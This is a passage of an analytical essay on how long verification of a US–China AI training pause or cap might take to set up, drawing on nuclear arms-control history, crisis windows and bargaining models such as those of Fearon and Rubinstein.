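Despite these weaknesses, the cases support three rough ranges for the time from political agreement to first inspection. It took two and a half to eight weeks where an organisation already had inspectors, rules and permission to enter. The INF Treaty took seven months and New START took a year, both between rivals who used simple tools and needed ratification. It took three and a half to four and a half years where the countries still had to write the procedures, where many of them had to ratify, or where one of the parties broke up. Verification was fully operational at the first inspection in some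 cases and up to about three and a half years later in others.

For a US–China pause or cap, the most relevant range for the time to a first inspection at declared data centres is seven months to a year. This range assumes that leaders want the deal, inspectors use existing methods and legislatures approve it without a long fight. In Gan's main example, seven months of a pause without inspection would use up more than a third of the time that cooperation can last. The parties could avoid this by starting the pause only when inspectors were ready, as the INF Treaty did with the destruction of missiles, but they would keep racing until then.

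They might also go faster by avoiding a treaty. The three shortest waits were for Iran's interim deal, the Iraqi inspections and the Syrian plan, none of which needed a US Senate vote. An American president could agree to an AI pause on his own authority and let Chinese inspectors in within weeks, if the companies cooperated and the law allowed it. A later president could end it just as easily. The Senate never ratified Iran's final deal, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018, when the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying.

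## Cases where verification was built before the agreement

The United States began a large research programme on detecting underground nuclear tests in 1959, 37 years before governments agreed on a treaty to ban them. People who want to build AI verification early find this history encouraging. For example, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that a joint American and Soviet experiment in 1988 helped arms control agreements progress. But tools can come before an agreement without causing it. If better tools were the cause, we would expect governments to have agreed soon after the tools improved. In several cases they agreed decades later or not at all.

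### Vela and the talks of 1958 to 1963

In 1958, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva to discuss whether a monitoring network could tell underground nuclear explosions from earthquakes. They had data from only one underground test, yet they agreed to recommend a network of 160 to 170 posts on land.

Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe how that agreement broke down. In January 1959, American negotiators said new tests in Nevada suggested that monitoring would be much harder than the experts had assumed. Later that year, American physicists presented the theory that a large cavity could muffle a test. Hans Bethe, who helped present it, recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned", because the theory implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. The technical work had left the two sides further apart, and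 the experts ended that round without a joint statement.

An American government panel called for more research, which became Project Vela. The United States had been spending about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology, and the government provided the $18 million or so that the panel recommended. Under Vela, American agencies set up about 125 standard seismic stations, most of them abroad, tried out instruments in deep boreholes and set off chemical explosions to test their methods.

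By the summer of 1962, the results had begun to change the American position. Researchers found that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, rather than the 100 estimated earlier. With fewer earthquakes to rule out, the United States needed fewer inspections of suspicious sites, and its demand fell from about 20 a year to between 8 and 10, and then to seven. Soviet offers varied between zero and three.

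This is good evidence that a tool can bring two sides closer, but other results made the Americans more doubtful. In 1961 they had set off a nuclear device about 350 metres underground in New Mexico, and the seismic data placed it 130 kilometres down. Under rules the Soviet Union had proposed, inspectors would have had to treat it as an earthquake. President Kennedy also seemed to lack the Senate votes for a comprehensive ban, even if the two sides had agreed on how many inspections to allow. In 1963 he settled for the treaty that left out underground tests.

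The tools were already better than the Americans realised. In 1960 the United States had offered to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which it thought corresponded to about 20 kilotons (a kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT). At the site the Soviet Union later used most, an explosion of only about 2.5 kilotons turned out to produce that magnitude. The muffling theory also proved hard to apply. By 1965, Vela had spent more than $3.2 million on a cavity for a small test explosion, but construction had not started.

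According to Richards and Zavales, by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the level Washington wanted in 1963. No comprehensive test ban followed, and in the three decades after the talks failed, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground nuclear tests.

The United States still had reasons to pay for Vela. It wanted to know what the Soviet Union was testing, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made better monitoring a condition of their support for the 1963 treaty. It could also build most of the system without Soviet permission, whereas an AI power would need its rival's permission to install devices in the rival's data centres.

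### The Group of Scientific Experts

In 1976, Sweden proposed an international group to study how countries could work together to detect nuclear tests. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019) describes this as an attempt to make at least partial progress while the superpowers disagreed over whether anyone could verify a test ban. The resulting Group of Scientific Experts, mostly seismologists, worked under the disarmament conference in Geneva for 20 years.

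The group first reviewed research, then designed a system for sharing seismic data. It held its first worldwide trial in 1984 and reported on a second in 1992. A third, close to the full system, began on 1 January 1995. Institutions in many countries contributed people and equipment, and much of the work took place outside the formal meetings.

For its first ten years, the group had little visible effect on negotiations. In August 1986, the Soviet Union proposed that countries exchange a more detailed class of seismic data, which widened what the experts could test. Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in 1985 and had already paused Soviet nuclear tests, so the change of leader is a more likely cause of the proposal than the 1984 trial.

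An episode from 1979 shows that a technical offer can achieve little by itself. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) report in *The Politics of Verification* that American negotiators proposed an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk. The Soviet Union accepted a few months later, but by then it had sent troops into Afghanistan, the United States had tightened its controls on technology exports, and Washington decided it could not supply the equipment it had offered.

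### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 to 1990

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Nixon's arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, but his defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Stations outside the testing country could have monitored compliance with any of these limits, so the choice among them did not depend on verification. The limit took effect only in 1976, which gave both sides almost two years to test larger warheads first.

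At the time, American experts could measure the size of a Soviet test to within a factor of 2, so 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Nixon and Ford administrations considered this accuracy adequate. Jimmy Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate to pursue a complete ban. The Reagan administration called the same method inadequate, and from 1981 to 1990 the United States accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

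The accusations came largely from a mistake about geology. Hot rock under the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, so a Soviet test looks bigger than an equal American one. Americans had seen the problem in 1965, when the formula used for Nevada tests put an 80-kiloton test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. In 1977, scientific reviewers for the US Air Force agreed to correct for it, but they chose about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have looked like about 470 kilotons with no correction and about 265 with half, according to a rough calculation from the formulas Richards and Zavales quote for the Nevada and Soviet sites.

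The treaty required each side to hand over data on some of its past tests, which would have reduced the uncertainty in the estimates. But this exchange was due only on ratification, and senators hesitated to ratify because the estimates were uncertain. The exchange finally took place in June 1988.

Scientists could also have reduced the uncertainty by combining several kinds of seismic wave. If each of *Z* independent methods is accurate to within a factor of *K*, together they are accurate to within a factor of *K*^(1/√*Z*). For example, three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of 2 are together accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. Stations inside the Soviet Union would have made this easier.

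Private scientists began to provide seismic monitoring stations in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, set up a joint monitoring project with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In September 1987, 14 American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions near the main Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk. Because they knew the size and location of each explosion, seismologists could measure how seismic waves travel through the local rock.

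The same month, the two governments agreed in principle to an official experiment. The timing suggests that the private project helped, but the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* recounts that specialists from both sides' nuclear weapons laboratories also met in Geneva that year. The private scientists probably did more to show that the Soviet Union would let in foreigners with instruments than to persuade the White House, which favoured a different technique.

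In that technique, called CORRTEX, engineers drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower a cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the size of the explosion. The Reagan administration claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The Soviet government preferred seismic measurements. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*, the two governments agreed in December 1987 to an experiment that could use either method, and promised to include the methods in the treaty's verification system if they proved accurate.

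For the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet teams measured an explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. After the second test, the White House said the two tests had shown that CORRTEX was effective and should allow Moscow to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

In Nevada, CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations estimated it at 140, the planned size. American officials insisted that the test was within the limit, and neither side pressed the matter. The two governments then completed a verification protocol. The US Senate approved the treaty in September 1990, and it entered into force on 11 December, more than 16 years after it was signed.

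The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* both say that the experiment's success led to ratification. Van der Vink and Paine argue instead that adequate verification had been feasible for years and that the Reagan and Bush administrations used doubts about it to avoid a complete ban. CORRTEX suited that aim because it requires a hole drilled near the explosion, so it cannot detect secret tests. A former Pentagon official said in 1988 that some of his colleagues valued the technique because every month spent discussing it delayed stricter limits.

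Paine worked for NRDC, which had its own monitoring project to defend, but his argument has independent support. In 1988, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that CORRTEX would not be much more accurate than well-calibrated seismic measurements. A Soviet foreign ministry official said that Moscow went along with CORRTEX to avoid offending Washington while the two were negotiating cuts in larger weapons programmes.

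The experiment probably helped to finish the protocol, because both governments had said in advance what they would do if it worked. The gain was modest. By the time they ratified the limit, both said they had observed it since 1976, and large tests had lost much of their military value.

### From the experts' network to the comprehensive ban

Governments negotiated a comprehensive nuclear test ban multilaterally from January 1994 to 1996. They could draw on the Group of Scientific Experts' work for the seismic part of the treaty's monitoring system, and they used that part as the model for the networks that detect radioactive particles and sound waves in the air and oceans. In the first attempt, between 1958 and 1963, negotiators spent years arguing about how many monitoring posts to build and where to put them. The experts' preparation almost certainly made the second attempt quicker, though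 the end of the Cold War makes it impossible to say by how much.

The decision to negotiate had other causes, which did not depend on better seismometers. In 1989, two Soviet tests accidentally released radioactive material, and a protest movement in Kazakhstan later won the closure of the Semipalatinsk site. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests again in October 1991, and France followed in April 1992. That September, the US Congress voted to suspend American tests and to end them after 1996 unless another country was still testing.

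The treaty has still not entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. Woo and Hoell say in *Leveraging the CTBT's verification provisions for promoting entry-into-force* that concerns about verification were a key reason, although they consider the monitoring system unparalleled in arms control. Some senators may have had sincere doubts, but after 20 years of preparation and a full-scale trial, it is hard to name a test that would have satisfied all of them.

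*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that much of the monitoring system works today. But inspectors can't visit the site of a suspicious event until the treaty is in force. Opponents can therefore object that nobody can check such events on the ground, and the lack of ratification allows that objection to persist, much as it did with the threshold treaty.

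### Toivanen's case for preparing early

Researchers on AI verification also cite the INF Treaty as evidence that tools can prompt an agreement. Toivanen (2017), in *The Frontiers of Technology in Warhead Verification*, argues that verification technology can shape negotiators' arguments and strategies. Toivanen's case study of the treaty, *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, finds that technical preparation had an important effect "but only after a period of latency". Specialists had developed the verification approaches before anyone raised the subject in the talks, so they were available once the politics changed.

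This is a weaker claim than the one people cite it for, since Toivanen does not find that the tools changed the politics. The largest change was in permission to inspect on the other side's territory. The INF Treaty was the first American treaty to let US inspectors onto Soviet soil and Soviet inspectors into the United States (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). The preparation was also incomplete, since the American inspection agency and the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk came after the signing. The INF Treaty is therefore clearer evidence for researching methods early than for having a complete system ready before talks.

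### Tools that no treaty has used

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked through the Trilateral Initiative on how the agency could verify plutonium and uranium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons. Inspectors had to confirm that a sealed container held weapons-grade material without learning anything about the weapon's design. The initiative developed an instrument with an information barrier, which lets inspectors confirm a few agreed properties while hiding the underlying measurements. Yes-or-no checks on AI training runs would work on the same principle.

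No verification agreement followed. Mayhew and colleagues attribute this mainly to a loss of political momentum, but technical questions also remained open. The partners had considered possible approaches only for plutonium. They had not settled how each could be sure that nobody had tampered with the equipment, or what would count as putting the material permanently beyond military use. The failure was therefore partly technical, and doubts about tampering are also a central problem for AI hardware.

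The two countries did make a uranium deal work in the same period. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted weapons-grade uranium and the United States bought it as reactor fuel. American monitors tracked the material through records, measurements and visits. Both governments wanted the trade for its own sake, which gave them a reason to make imperfect monitoring work.

From 2007 to 2015, the United Kingdom and Norway worked out procedures for checking that a country had dismantled a nuclear warhead, again without revealing its design. No state has agreed to dismantle warheads under those procedures. This is only weak evidence against preparing early, because the project was research and no government was negotiating a treaty that needed it, but it does show that such tools can go unused for years. A new United Nations expert group on the subject is expected to begin work in 2027.

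### What caused what

The table compares the main cases by the state of the tools and the political interest in a deal.

| Case | State of the tools | Political interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive test ban, 1963 | Better than the Americans believed | Leaders in favour, US Senate doubtful | A treaty that left out underground tests |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1970s and 1980s | As good as Washington had wanted in 1963 | Carter in favour, Reagan opposed | No treaty |
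| INF Treaty, 1987 | Methods developed, some equipment unfinished | Strong on both sides | A treaty with inspections |
| Threshold treaty, 1990 | Adequate since 1974 by Nixon's and Ford's standard | Enough for a limit both already observed | Ratified after 16 years |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Tested worldwide | Enough to sign, too little in the US Senate | Signed but not in force |
| Trilateral Initiative, 2002 | A method for plutonium, with doubts about tampering | Fading | No agreement |

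Political will explains the timing of the comprehensive nuclear test ban better than the availability of verification tools does. If the tools had been enough, the ban should have come soon after the late 1960s, but it came when leaders and parliaments changed their minds about testing. Political will also explains why some of the tools existed. The United States created its Vela detection program because it was already negotiating a ban.

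Political will doesn't explain everything, though. In 1963, Kennedy and Khrushchev both appeared to want a comprehensive ban, but their treaty left out the tests they couldn't agree how to verify. The Group of Scientific Experts kept working through years when Washington opposed a ban, so its network design was ready when American support returned. The record fits Toivanen's idea of latency well, although some tools are never used because the change they depend on never comes.

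Joint work may also build trust, whatever the tools can do. The 1988 experiment is the best evidence, because the deal survived a reading that seemed to show a violation. In 1990 the Bush administration also softened its accusations, saying only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. But by then it had received Soviet data, and Reagan had left office, so trust between scientists is only one possible reason. The quarrel of 1959 and the six years of the Trilateral Initiative are evidence that joint work does not always build trust. It seems to help when both governments already want the result, and it can do harm when one side uses it to explain how the other might cheat.

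Two AI powers could copy the 1988 experiment without signing a treaty. Each would carry out a training run of known size in one of its own data centres and let the other measure it. This would be useful even if the tools performed badly, because the two governments would learn the size of the measurement errors before a doubtful reading became a public accusation, as it did in the 1980s. With a tool accurate only to within a factor of 2, a legal run of 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations might look like one of 1.8 × 10²⁶, well over a cap of 10²⁶. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as proof that shared testing can come before agreement, but warns that 20 years would be too long for AI and recommends short, repeated trials, which could start unofficially.

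## Whether ready tools shorten negotiations in a crisis

Within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on an emergency line between their capitals and signed the partial test ban, after almost five years of talks. Some supporters of early AI verification hope that a future AI crisis would make leaders just as willing to deal, and that finished tools would let them agree on more. Their argument has four premises:

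1. A crisis can open a political window, in which leaders accept restraint that they would normally refuse.
2. The window is short.
3. Verification is among the slowest parts of a deal to prepare.
4. Leaders would use the tools that others had prepared for them.

### What a year's delay could cost

Suppose negotiators need three months to settle the political terms of a cap and another 12 to design its verification. If the verification were already designed, they would need only the three months.

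Nobody knows how long a window would last. As an illustration, if windows lasted six months on average and closed at a constant rate, an open window would have about a 15% chance of closing in any month. The chance that it was still open after *t* months would be e^(−*t*/6), or 61% after three months and 8% after 15 months.

| Average length of a window | Still open after 3 months | Still open after 15 months |
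|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 22% | Under 0.1% |
| 6 months | 61% | 8% |
| 12 months | 78% | 29% |
| 24 months | 88% | 54% |

Finished verification tools help most when the window for reaching an agreement lasts about six months to a year. Shorter windows usually close before even a three-month negotiation ends, and longer ones leave some time to build the tools.

The result also depends on which part of the talks is slow. If the political terms took 12 months and verification only three, finished tools would raise the chance from 8% to 14%. They would not raise it at all if engineers could do their three months of work while diplomats negotiated the terms. If verification were the slow part but leaders were only 50% likely to trust the finished tools, the chance would be about 34% instead of 61%.

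### Whether an AI crisis would open a window

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, makes the fullest case that ready tools could shorten negotiations in a crisis. It argues that competition between the United States and China makes binding rules on AI almost impossible in normal times, but that a highly visible disaster can change this by making inaction look worse than cooperation.

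Three crises differed in how much international cooperation followed. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed in all the major economies at once, officials broadly understood how the trouble spread, and central banks already had the powers to respond. New international rules for banks followed. In 2017, the WannaCry malware locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had the job of acting. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, yet governments disputed its origin, blamed one another, competed for vaccines and built little that would help them respond together to the next such threat.

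Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers equally, people respect the relevant experts, and institutions for working together already exist. This is plausible, but they chose the cases for variety, and none of them involved two rivals giving up a technology that each thought might decide their contest.

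The 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident is a closer parallel because it led to agreements between Cold War rivals. Five months later, governments adopted conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and on helping each other afterwards. But the conventions did not limit weapons or provide for inspections, so they are more like the US–China incident channel than a cap.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a small test of the same idea. It did China no obvious harm, and the American and Chinese governments later discussed alerts rather than limits. A larger disaster might push them to discuss limits, but it could also make agreement harder. If a Chinese system crippled American hospitals, Washington might respond with sanctions or an attack instead of offering a deal.

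The length of the window is even less certain. Wilkinson and colleagues say that windows close when attention moves on, interest groups recover their influence or another crisis begins, but they don't measure how long this takes. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking law after the 2008 financial crisis, passed in July 2010, almost two years after the worst of the panic. If an AI crisis kept leaders' attention for that long, they might still be able to reach an agreement after a year of work on verification.

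A crisis may also lead governments to adopt the wrong measure. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, on the blog Noahpinion, supports preparation partly because a political backlash against AI could bring poorly reasoned policies, such as broad bans on new data centres. Leaders in a hurry could choose such a ban just because satellites can check it fairly well. Ready-made tools might then change what the two sides agree to without making them agree sooner.

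### What takes the time

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should prepare now to regulate AI and decide later whether to do so. They say it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers. A government that starts only once the danger is unmistakable will therefore probably miss "the decisive window for proportionate action".

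Unlike a political window, theirs closes because the technology advances, even if leaders are still eager to act. They also write mainly about domestic regulators and oppose a treaty that would prohibit frontier AI. Their point about lead times still applies to verification, which needs many of the same experts, but it doesn't establish that verification would take longer than the rest of a deal between rivals.

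Past arms control agreements give mixed evidence on whether ready tools shorten negotiations, since procedures and ratification often took longer than equipment. For AI, the two sides would also have to agree on what counts as dangerous, including which training runs to forbid, and a tool such as a network tap can't settle that. The Center for American Progress recommends that US–China talks establish a way to define urgent safety concerns, which suggests the talks are at an early stage.

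Wilkinson and colleagues propose preparing the text of agreements as well as the tools. They cite a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which cut the use of certain refrigerant gases. A full draft existed years before governments were ready to accept it, and once they were ready, they could finish the deal relatively quickly. This is good evidence that drafts can be useful after a long wait, but weaker evidence about crises, because no disaster prompted the amendment.

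They add that such a draft needs a fixed core that states already agree on, parts negotiators can adapt to the crisis, and existing bodies to carry it out. For a halt to advanced AI, the closest thing to a ready text is probably *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would give negotiators clauses to start from, but researchers at an American institute wrote it, and neither government has accepted its core.

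Drafts can also go out of date. Winter and Bullock give the example of a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that covered only AI models costing more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. A treaty with a fixed cap of 10²⁶ operations could become obsolete just as quickly, so a draft should specify who may change the cap and how.

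Beijing's attitude to inspection may take the longest to settle. Wilkinson and colleagues say that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential models and training processes. If a crisis changed that position, inspectors could use the simpler methods that already exist. Otherwise, negotiators would need tools that reveal less, and those are the least finished. Engineers couldn't know which tools to finish first until somebody asked Beijing what it would accept.

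Finished tools don't help until people adopt them. Two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft had released a software update that would block it, but many organisations, including parts of Britain's health service, had not installed the update.

### An improvised deal in stages

Some supporters of slowing AI down expect a crisis agreement to begin with improvised measures. They think reaching it would be more like the Cuban missile crisis than like the years of talks behind a normal treaty. During the 13 days of that crisis, John F. Kennedy and about 15 advisers worked from incomplete information.

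On this view, emergency decisions would take up the first two to four weeks. The president would ask how large the American lead was, whether China might have hidden data centres, what each side would do without a deal and what would end a slowdown. American AI companies might sign a voluntary charter and check each other's compliance while diplomats approached Beijing.

The two powers would then make an interim deal to buy about three months. It would restrict the few data centres large enough to train an AI system that could rapidly improve its successors. It would rely on spies, satellites and inspectors, because leaders in a hurry would use only tools they already trusted. During those months, governments would put enormous resources into verification and negotiate a more durable deal, perhaps with legislatures and other countries involved. Work on advanced chips and cryptographic proofs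 could wait until then, since its money and staff might grow a hundredfold or more.

The main strength of this plan is its speed. If the window for a deal lasts six months on average, the chance that it is still open is 93% after two weeks and 86% after four. It falls to 61% after three months, which is how long a full deal takes with finished tools.

The claim about trust also seems right. In 1962, Kennedy relied on photographs from spy planes, which his analysts already knew how to read. A president who had never heard of a network tap would be unlikely to risk the country's lead by relying on one, and China's leaders would have even less reason to trust an American device. But leaders might trust the tap in a crisis if intelligence agencies and inspectors from both countries had already used it in joint trials.

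An interim deal could also set limits that simple tools can verify. For example, a large training run needs fast network connections between thousands of chips. The two sides could remove those connections from their biggest data centres, and inspectors could check by eye that nobody had put them back. The inspections would reveal little about anyone's models. Removing the connections would interrupt some permitted uses of the chips, and companies could still look for better training methods on smaller machines, but those weaknesses are tolerable in a deal that lasts three months.

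Ready tools matter more if the deal lasts longer. Iran's six-month interim deal, for example, lasted about 18 months before the parties reached a final one. An interim AI deal might need extensions too, and by then the sense of emergency that made it possible could have faded. The deal itself might contribute to this, since a president who has announced a slowdown can tell voters that the problem is under control.

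### Work that money cannot hurry

Whether work on the advanced tools can wait depends on how much a large budget would speed it up. Suppose today's small field would need 24 months to finish a monitoring device. If a hundred times as many people could share 20 months of that work, the job would take just over four months, and a window that lasts six months on average would have a 50% chance of still being open. If they could share only 12 months of it, the job would take just over a year, and the chance would fall to 13%. In both cases, the three-month interim deal would expire before the device was ready.

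COVID-19 vaccines are the most encouraging precedent. Regulators authorised the first ones within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence, partly because governments paid companies to run trials and build production lines at the same time. But researchers had also done decades of work on the underlying methods before the crisis.

Several steps in verification take time even with a larger budget. A new chip has to go through design, manufacture and testing in order. Attackers need time to study a device before their failure to defeat it is good evidence that it is secure. The two governments also have to agree on inspection rules, and hiring more lawyers can't make the other government answer sooner.

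A sudden increase in staff also creates work. If a field of about 50 people grew to 5,000, each experienced person would have 99 newcomers to train. Some newcomers would bring useful skills from intelligence or nuclear inspection, and AI systems could help write software. But the newcomers would still have to learn how training runs work and convince the other side that their tools were trustworthy.

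Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, because the stakes are so high that even a 5% chance of a useful result would justify the money. That may be a good reason to fund verification, but it doesn't help much in deciding what to do first when there are too few people to do everything at once. Supporters of improvisation are right that inspection rules, chip records and satellite analysis should come before elaborate cryptography, but they are less convincing when they put off nearly everything advanced. Joint tests and secure hardware design should start early because they take so long, even if nobody could use the results in the first month of a crisis.

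### Why a lasting deal can take longer to agree

Verification could also slow the talks down. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon explains why with a model in which states first bargain over an agreement, then enforce it in a repeated game where each is tempted to cheat.

Earlier theorists concentrated on enforcement. They argued that states can cooperate if they care enough about the future, because each can punish the other's cheating later. Two countries may leave each other's spy satellites alone, for instance, because each could retaliate for an attack. Fearon accepts this but points out that a state that cares about the future also has more reason to hold out for better terms, because it expects to live with the deal for many years. He argues that such holding out may explain the early arms competition of the Cold War better than theories that look only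 at enforcement.

A simplified example illustrates the size of the effect. Two powers would both accept a freeze that leaves the leader either 4 or 6 months ahead, but the leader wants 6 and the follower wants 4. Each side gains 1 extra point for every month of the deal if it gets its preferred terms, and loses 3 points for every month it waits. If the deal will last 60 months, the better terms are worth 60 points. Waiting another month is then just worthwhile if the other side gives way at a rate of 5% a month, since 5% of 60 is 3. If both sides give way at that rate, the first does so after 10 months on average. The average wait falls to two months for a 12-month deal and about two weeks for a three-month deal.

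The next table adds the six-month window. In its middle column, neither side considers that the window may close. In the last column both do, and each values even the less favourable terms at 3 points a month, so each has more to lose by waiting.

| Length of the deal | Chance of agreement in time if both ignore the window | Chance if both fear it will close |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 92% | 95% |
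| 12 months | 75% | 90% |
| 60 months | 38% | 87% |

A long deal is much harder to reach than a short one if the governments ignore how limited their time to agree is, but only slightly harder if both fear losing the opportunity. A crisis that frightens both governments would therefore weaken Fearon's effect. The effect would return if either side thought the opportunity would last or another would soon follow.

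Better verification lengthens these talks because it helps a deal last. In Gan's main example, halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation from 18.9 months to 31.8. With the points used here, and with both sides ignoring the window, that would lengthen the average wait for a concession from 3.2 months to 5.3. Two extra months of haggling would cancel only a small part of the time saved if finished tools removed a year of design work, but would exceed the time saved if verification was never what delayed a deal.

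Fearon's argument gives some support to an interim deal, since neither side has much reason to hold out for better terms that expire in three months. The hard bargaining comes over the durable deal, which may last a very long time. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would spread the development of AI far more capable than people over "maybe a decade or so". The two governments might also fight over the interim deal if they expected to keep renewing it, because its terms would then last much longer than three months.

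### Whether a brake encourages speed

Preparing tools for a future crisis could make the crisis more likely, because leaders who believe they can stop an AI race at short notice may let it go further first. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people protected against a harm may take less care to avoid it.

Suppose a government will accept at most a 10% chance of catastrophe. Without a verification system, it stops developing AI when the danger reaches 10%. With a system that it expects to make an emergency pause work 80% of the time, it lets the danger rise to 50%, because it thinks only a fifth of that will remain. If its estimate is right, it ends up with more advanced AI and the same 10% risk. If the pause would really work only 40% of the time, the risk is 30%, three times what it was without the system.

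The usual reply is that governments in a race go fast because they fear the rival, whether or not they could stop. If the race would carry a 40% risk in any case, a brake that works only 40% of the time reduces it to 24%. The events of 2026 fit this reply better, because the United States and China kept racing without any tested way to verify a pause. Trump's promise not to put on the brakes did not suggest that lacking one had made him more cautious.

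The worry is greater for companies and officials who already take the danger seriously. They could use the prospect of a later pause as a reason not to seek one now, although stopping at the right moment is harder than stopping early. Wilkinson and colleagues call preparation for a crisis "second-best" and would prefer governments to agree before one. But a government that finds early talks difficult could easily use its crisis plan as an excuse to put them off.

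Winter and Bullock address a different fear, that a regulator with new powers will use them too soon or unwisely. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the regulators, and that most of their proposals provide information and expertise instead of powers that officials could abuse. The same reply works for satellite analysts and inspectors, but less well for chips that can block the training of a model, because whoever controls that function has a great deal of power.

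Publishing how often the tools fail would reduce the moral hazard, because the extra risk in the example came from a government that was too confident in its ability to stop. The two powers could also agree in advance on the warning signs that would start a pause. A leader who wanted to go a little further would then have to break that agreement, though compliance with it would also need to be verified.

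## Which side gains when talks are delayed

Negotiations between the United States and China over a cap on AI training could take a year for either of two reasons. The delay is forced if engineers are still building the devices that would check the cap, and chosen if the devices are finished but one government holds out because it expects better terms later.

If verification tools are ready in advance, talks don't have to wait for them to be built. A government can still stall, but it can't plausibly blame missing tools. Until the tools exist, outsiders often can't tell whether a delay is forced or deliberate. A government that wants to wait can even create a forced delay by underfunding its own verification programme.

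Two months after Trump and Xi agreed on the AI incident channel, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Bessent did not say in his prepared remarks on the AI dialogue whether the channel was working. Missing technology could not have been the excuse for the slow start, because the channel needs staff, telephones and a list of what to report, but no new devices. Ordinary bureaucracy may explain the wait, since two months isn't long.

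### How patience affects the terms

The economist Ariel Rubinstein (1982) worked out in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* how losses from delay affect a bargain. Two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal. They take turns until one accepts, and each round of delay leaves both worse off.

In one version, a share that arrives a round later is worth δ₁ times as much to player 1 and δ₂ times as much to player 2. Both numbers are below 1, and a higher number means more patience. Let *x* be the share player 1 keeps when it proposes, and *y* the share player 2 keeps when it proposes. Player 1 has to offer just enough that player 2 wouldn't gain by waiting for its own turn, so 1 − *x* = δ₂*y*. By the same reasoning, 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*. Together these give player 1's share when it makes the first proposal:

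*x* = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both players lose 1% of the value with each round, player 1 gets 50.3%. If player 1 loses 1% and player 2 loses 2%, player 1 gets 67%.

In the frozen-lead example, with a 20% chance of undetected cheating on each side, the leader accepts a lead of at least 4.2 months and the follower accepts one of at most 6.2, so they are bargaining over a 2-month range. If the leader loses 1% with each round of delay and the follower loses 2%, they freeze the lead at about 5.5 months. If the rates are reversed, making the follower more patient, they freeze it at about 4.9 months.

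The result depends heavily on whether delay shrinks the pie by a proportion or costs each player a fixed amount. If each player loses a fixed amount per round, a first proposer who loses even slightly less than the other player gets the whole pie. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, in which the players had unequal discount factors, found that fairness and learning affected the outcome as well as rational calculation, and that players were inclined to refuse unequal offers. Proposing first gives little advantage when rounds are short, and *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) finds that the advantage passes to the second player if both can make slightly costly public commitments before each round.

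Nobody stalls in Rubinstein's bargaining model. Both players can work out where the bargaining would lead, so the second player accepts the first offer. Patience changes the terms but doesn't cause delay. Explaining delay requires another assumption, such as one side not knowing how patient the other is, which *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* studies. An impatient government might then wait in order to look patient.

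*Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) describes another possibility, which fits AI better. In its model, the players' payoffs during a disagreement depend on a separate game that they play while they bargain. For two AI powers, that game is the AI race. If the players are patient enough, they may delay agreement even though both are rational and fully informed, and the length of the delay depends on the separate game's payoffs.

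### A lead that moves during the talks

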